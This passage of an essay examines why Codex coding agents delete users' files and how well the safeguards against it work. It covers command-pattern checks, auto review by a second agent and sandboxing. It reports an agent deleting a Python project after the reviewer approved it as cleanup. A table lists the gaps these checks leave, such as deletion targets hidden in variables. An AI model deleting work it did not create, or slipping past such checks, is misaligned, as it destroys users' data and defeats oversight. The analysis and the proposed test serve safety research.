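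Vaughan describes two further checks in Codex. One looks for dangerous command patterns, and OpenAI extended it on 16 July 2026 to recognize more ways of writing a forced `rm`. It can recognize `rm -rf ~`, but it can't determine what `rm -rf "$target"` would delete unless it also works out what the variable contains. Vaughan writes that the check already blocked `rm -rf` regardless of the user's approval settings. This is hard to reconcile with the home directories lost that same month, unless the deletions took a form it didn't recognize.

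The other check is auto review, in which a second AI agent judges risky requests in place of the user. Vaughan cites figures from OpenAI's alignment team showing that it catches 96.1% of malicious behavior and reduces interruptions about 200-fold. When it refuses a request, the coding agent finds a safer alternative by itself more than half the time. The 96.1% figure may not apply to careless deletion, which is a different problem from malicious behavior.

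In April 2026, a Codex user reported losing a Python project after auto review approved its deletion. The agent was rewriting the project in the Go language and deleted the original when it judged the new version complete enough. Vaughan names the agent as Sol, which OpenAI hadn't released by then, so he has at least that detail wrong. If the rest is accurate, the reviewer approved the deletion as cleanup after a finished job without establishing that the job was finished.

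| Protection | Loss it can prevent | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about uncommitted changes | An agent reverting the user's edits | Databases and files outside Git; everything, if the model ignores the warning |
| Writing limited to the workspace | Deletion of the home directory or another project | Notes, data and unfinished work in the project |
| Network access off by default | Deletion of a remote database or cloud volume | Local files; any service the user allows |
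| Detection of dangerous commands | Well-known forms of forced deletion | Unfamiliar forms; targets hidden in variables |
| Auto review | Deletions that look risky to a second model | Deletions that look like ordinary cleanup |

These protections are worth having, but their success would be very weak evidence of where the agents' habits came from. A sandbox blocks a deletion whether the agent thought the folder was empty, didn't care what was in it, typed a stray space or followed an attacker's instructions, and it would work just as well on a model that had never trained in a container. The same is true of YoloFS, which holds back changes until the user accepts them.

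Changing the prompt could reveal more, because a prompt can state a fact without giving an order. The Codex warning states a fact and gives an order, so its effect can't show whether the model had lacked information or care. A developer could test the same model with two versions of the warning on machines with valuable files. One would say only that the folder contains the user's uncommitted work, and the other only that the agent must not discard work it didn't create. If the fact alone prevented most of the losses, false beliefs would be the likelier cause. If the model kept deleting the files until it received the order, the cause would be a lack of care. The test needs no retraining, so outside researchers could run it too.
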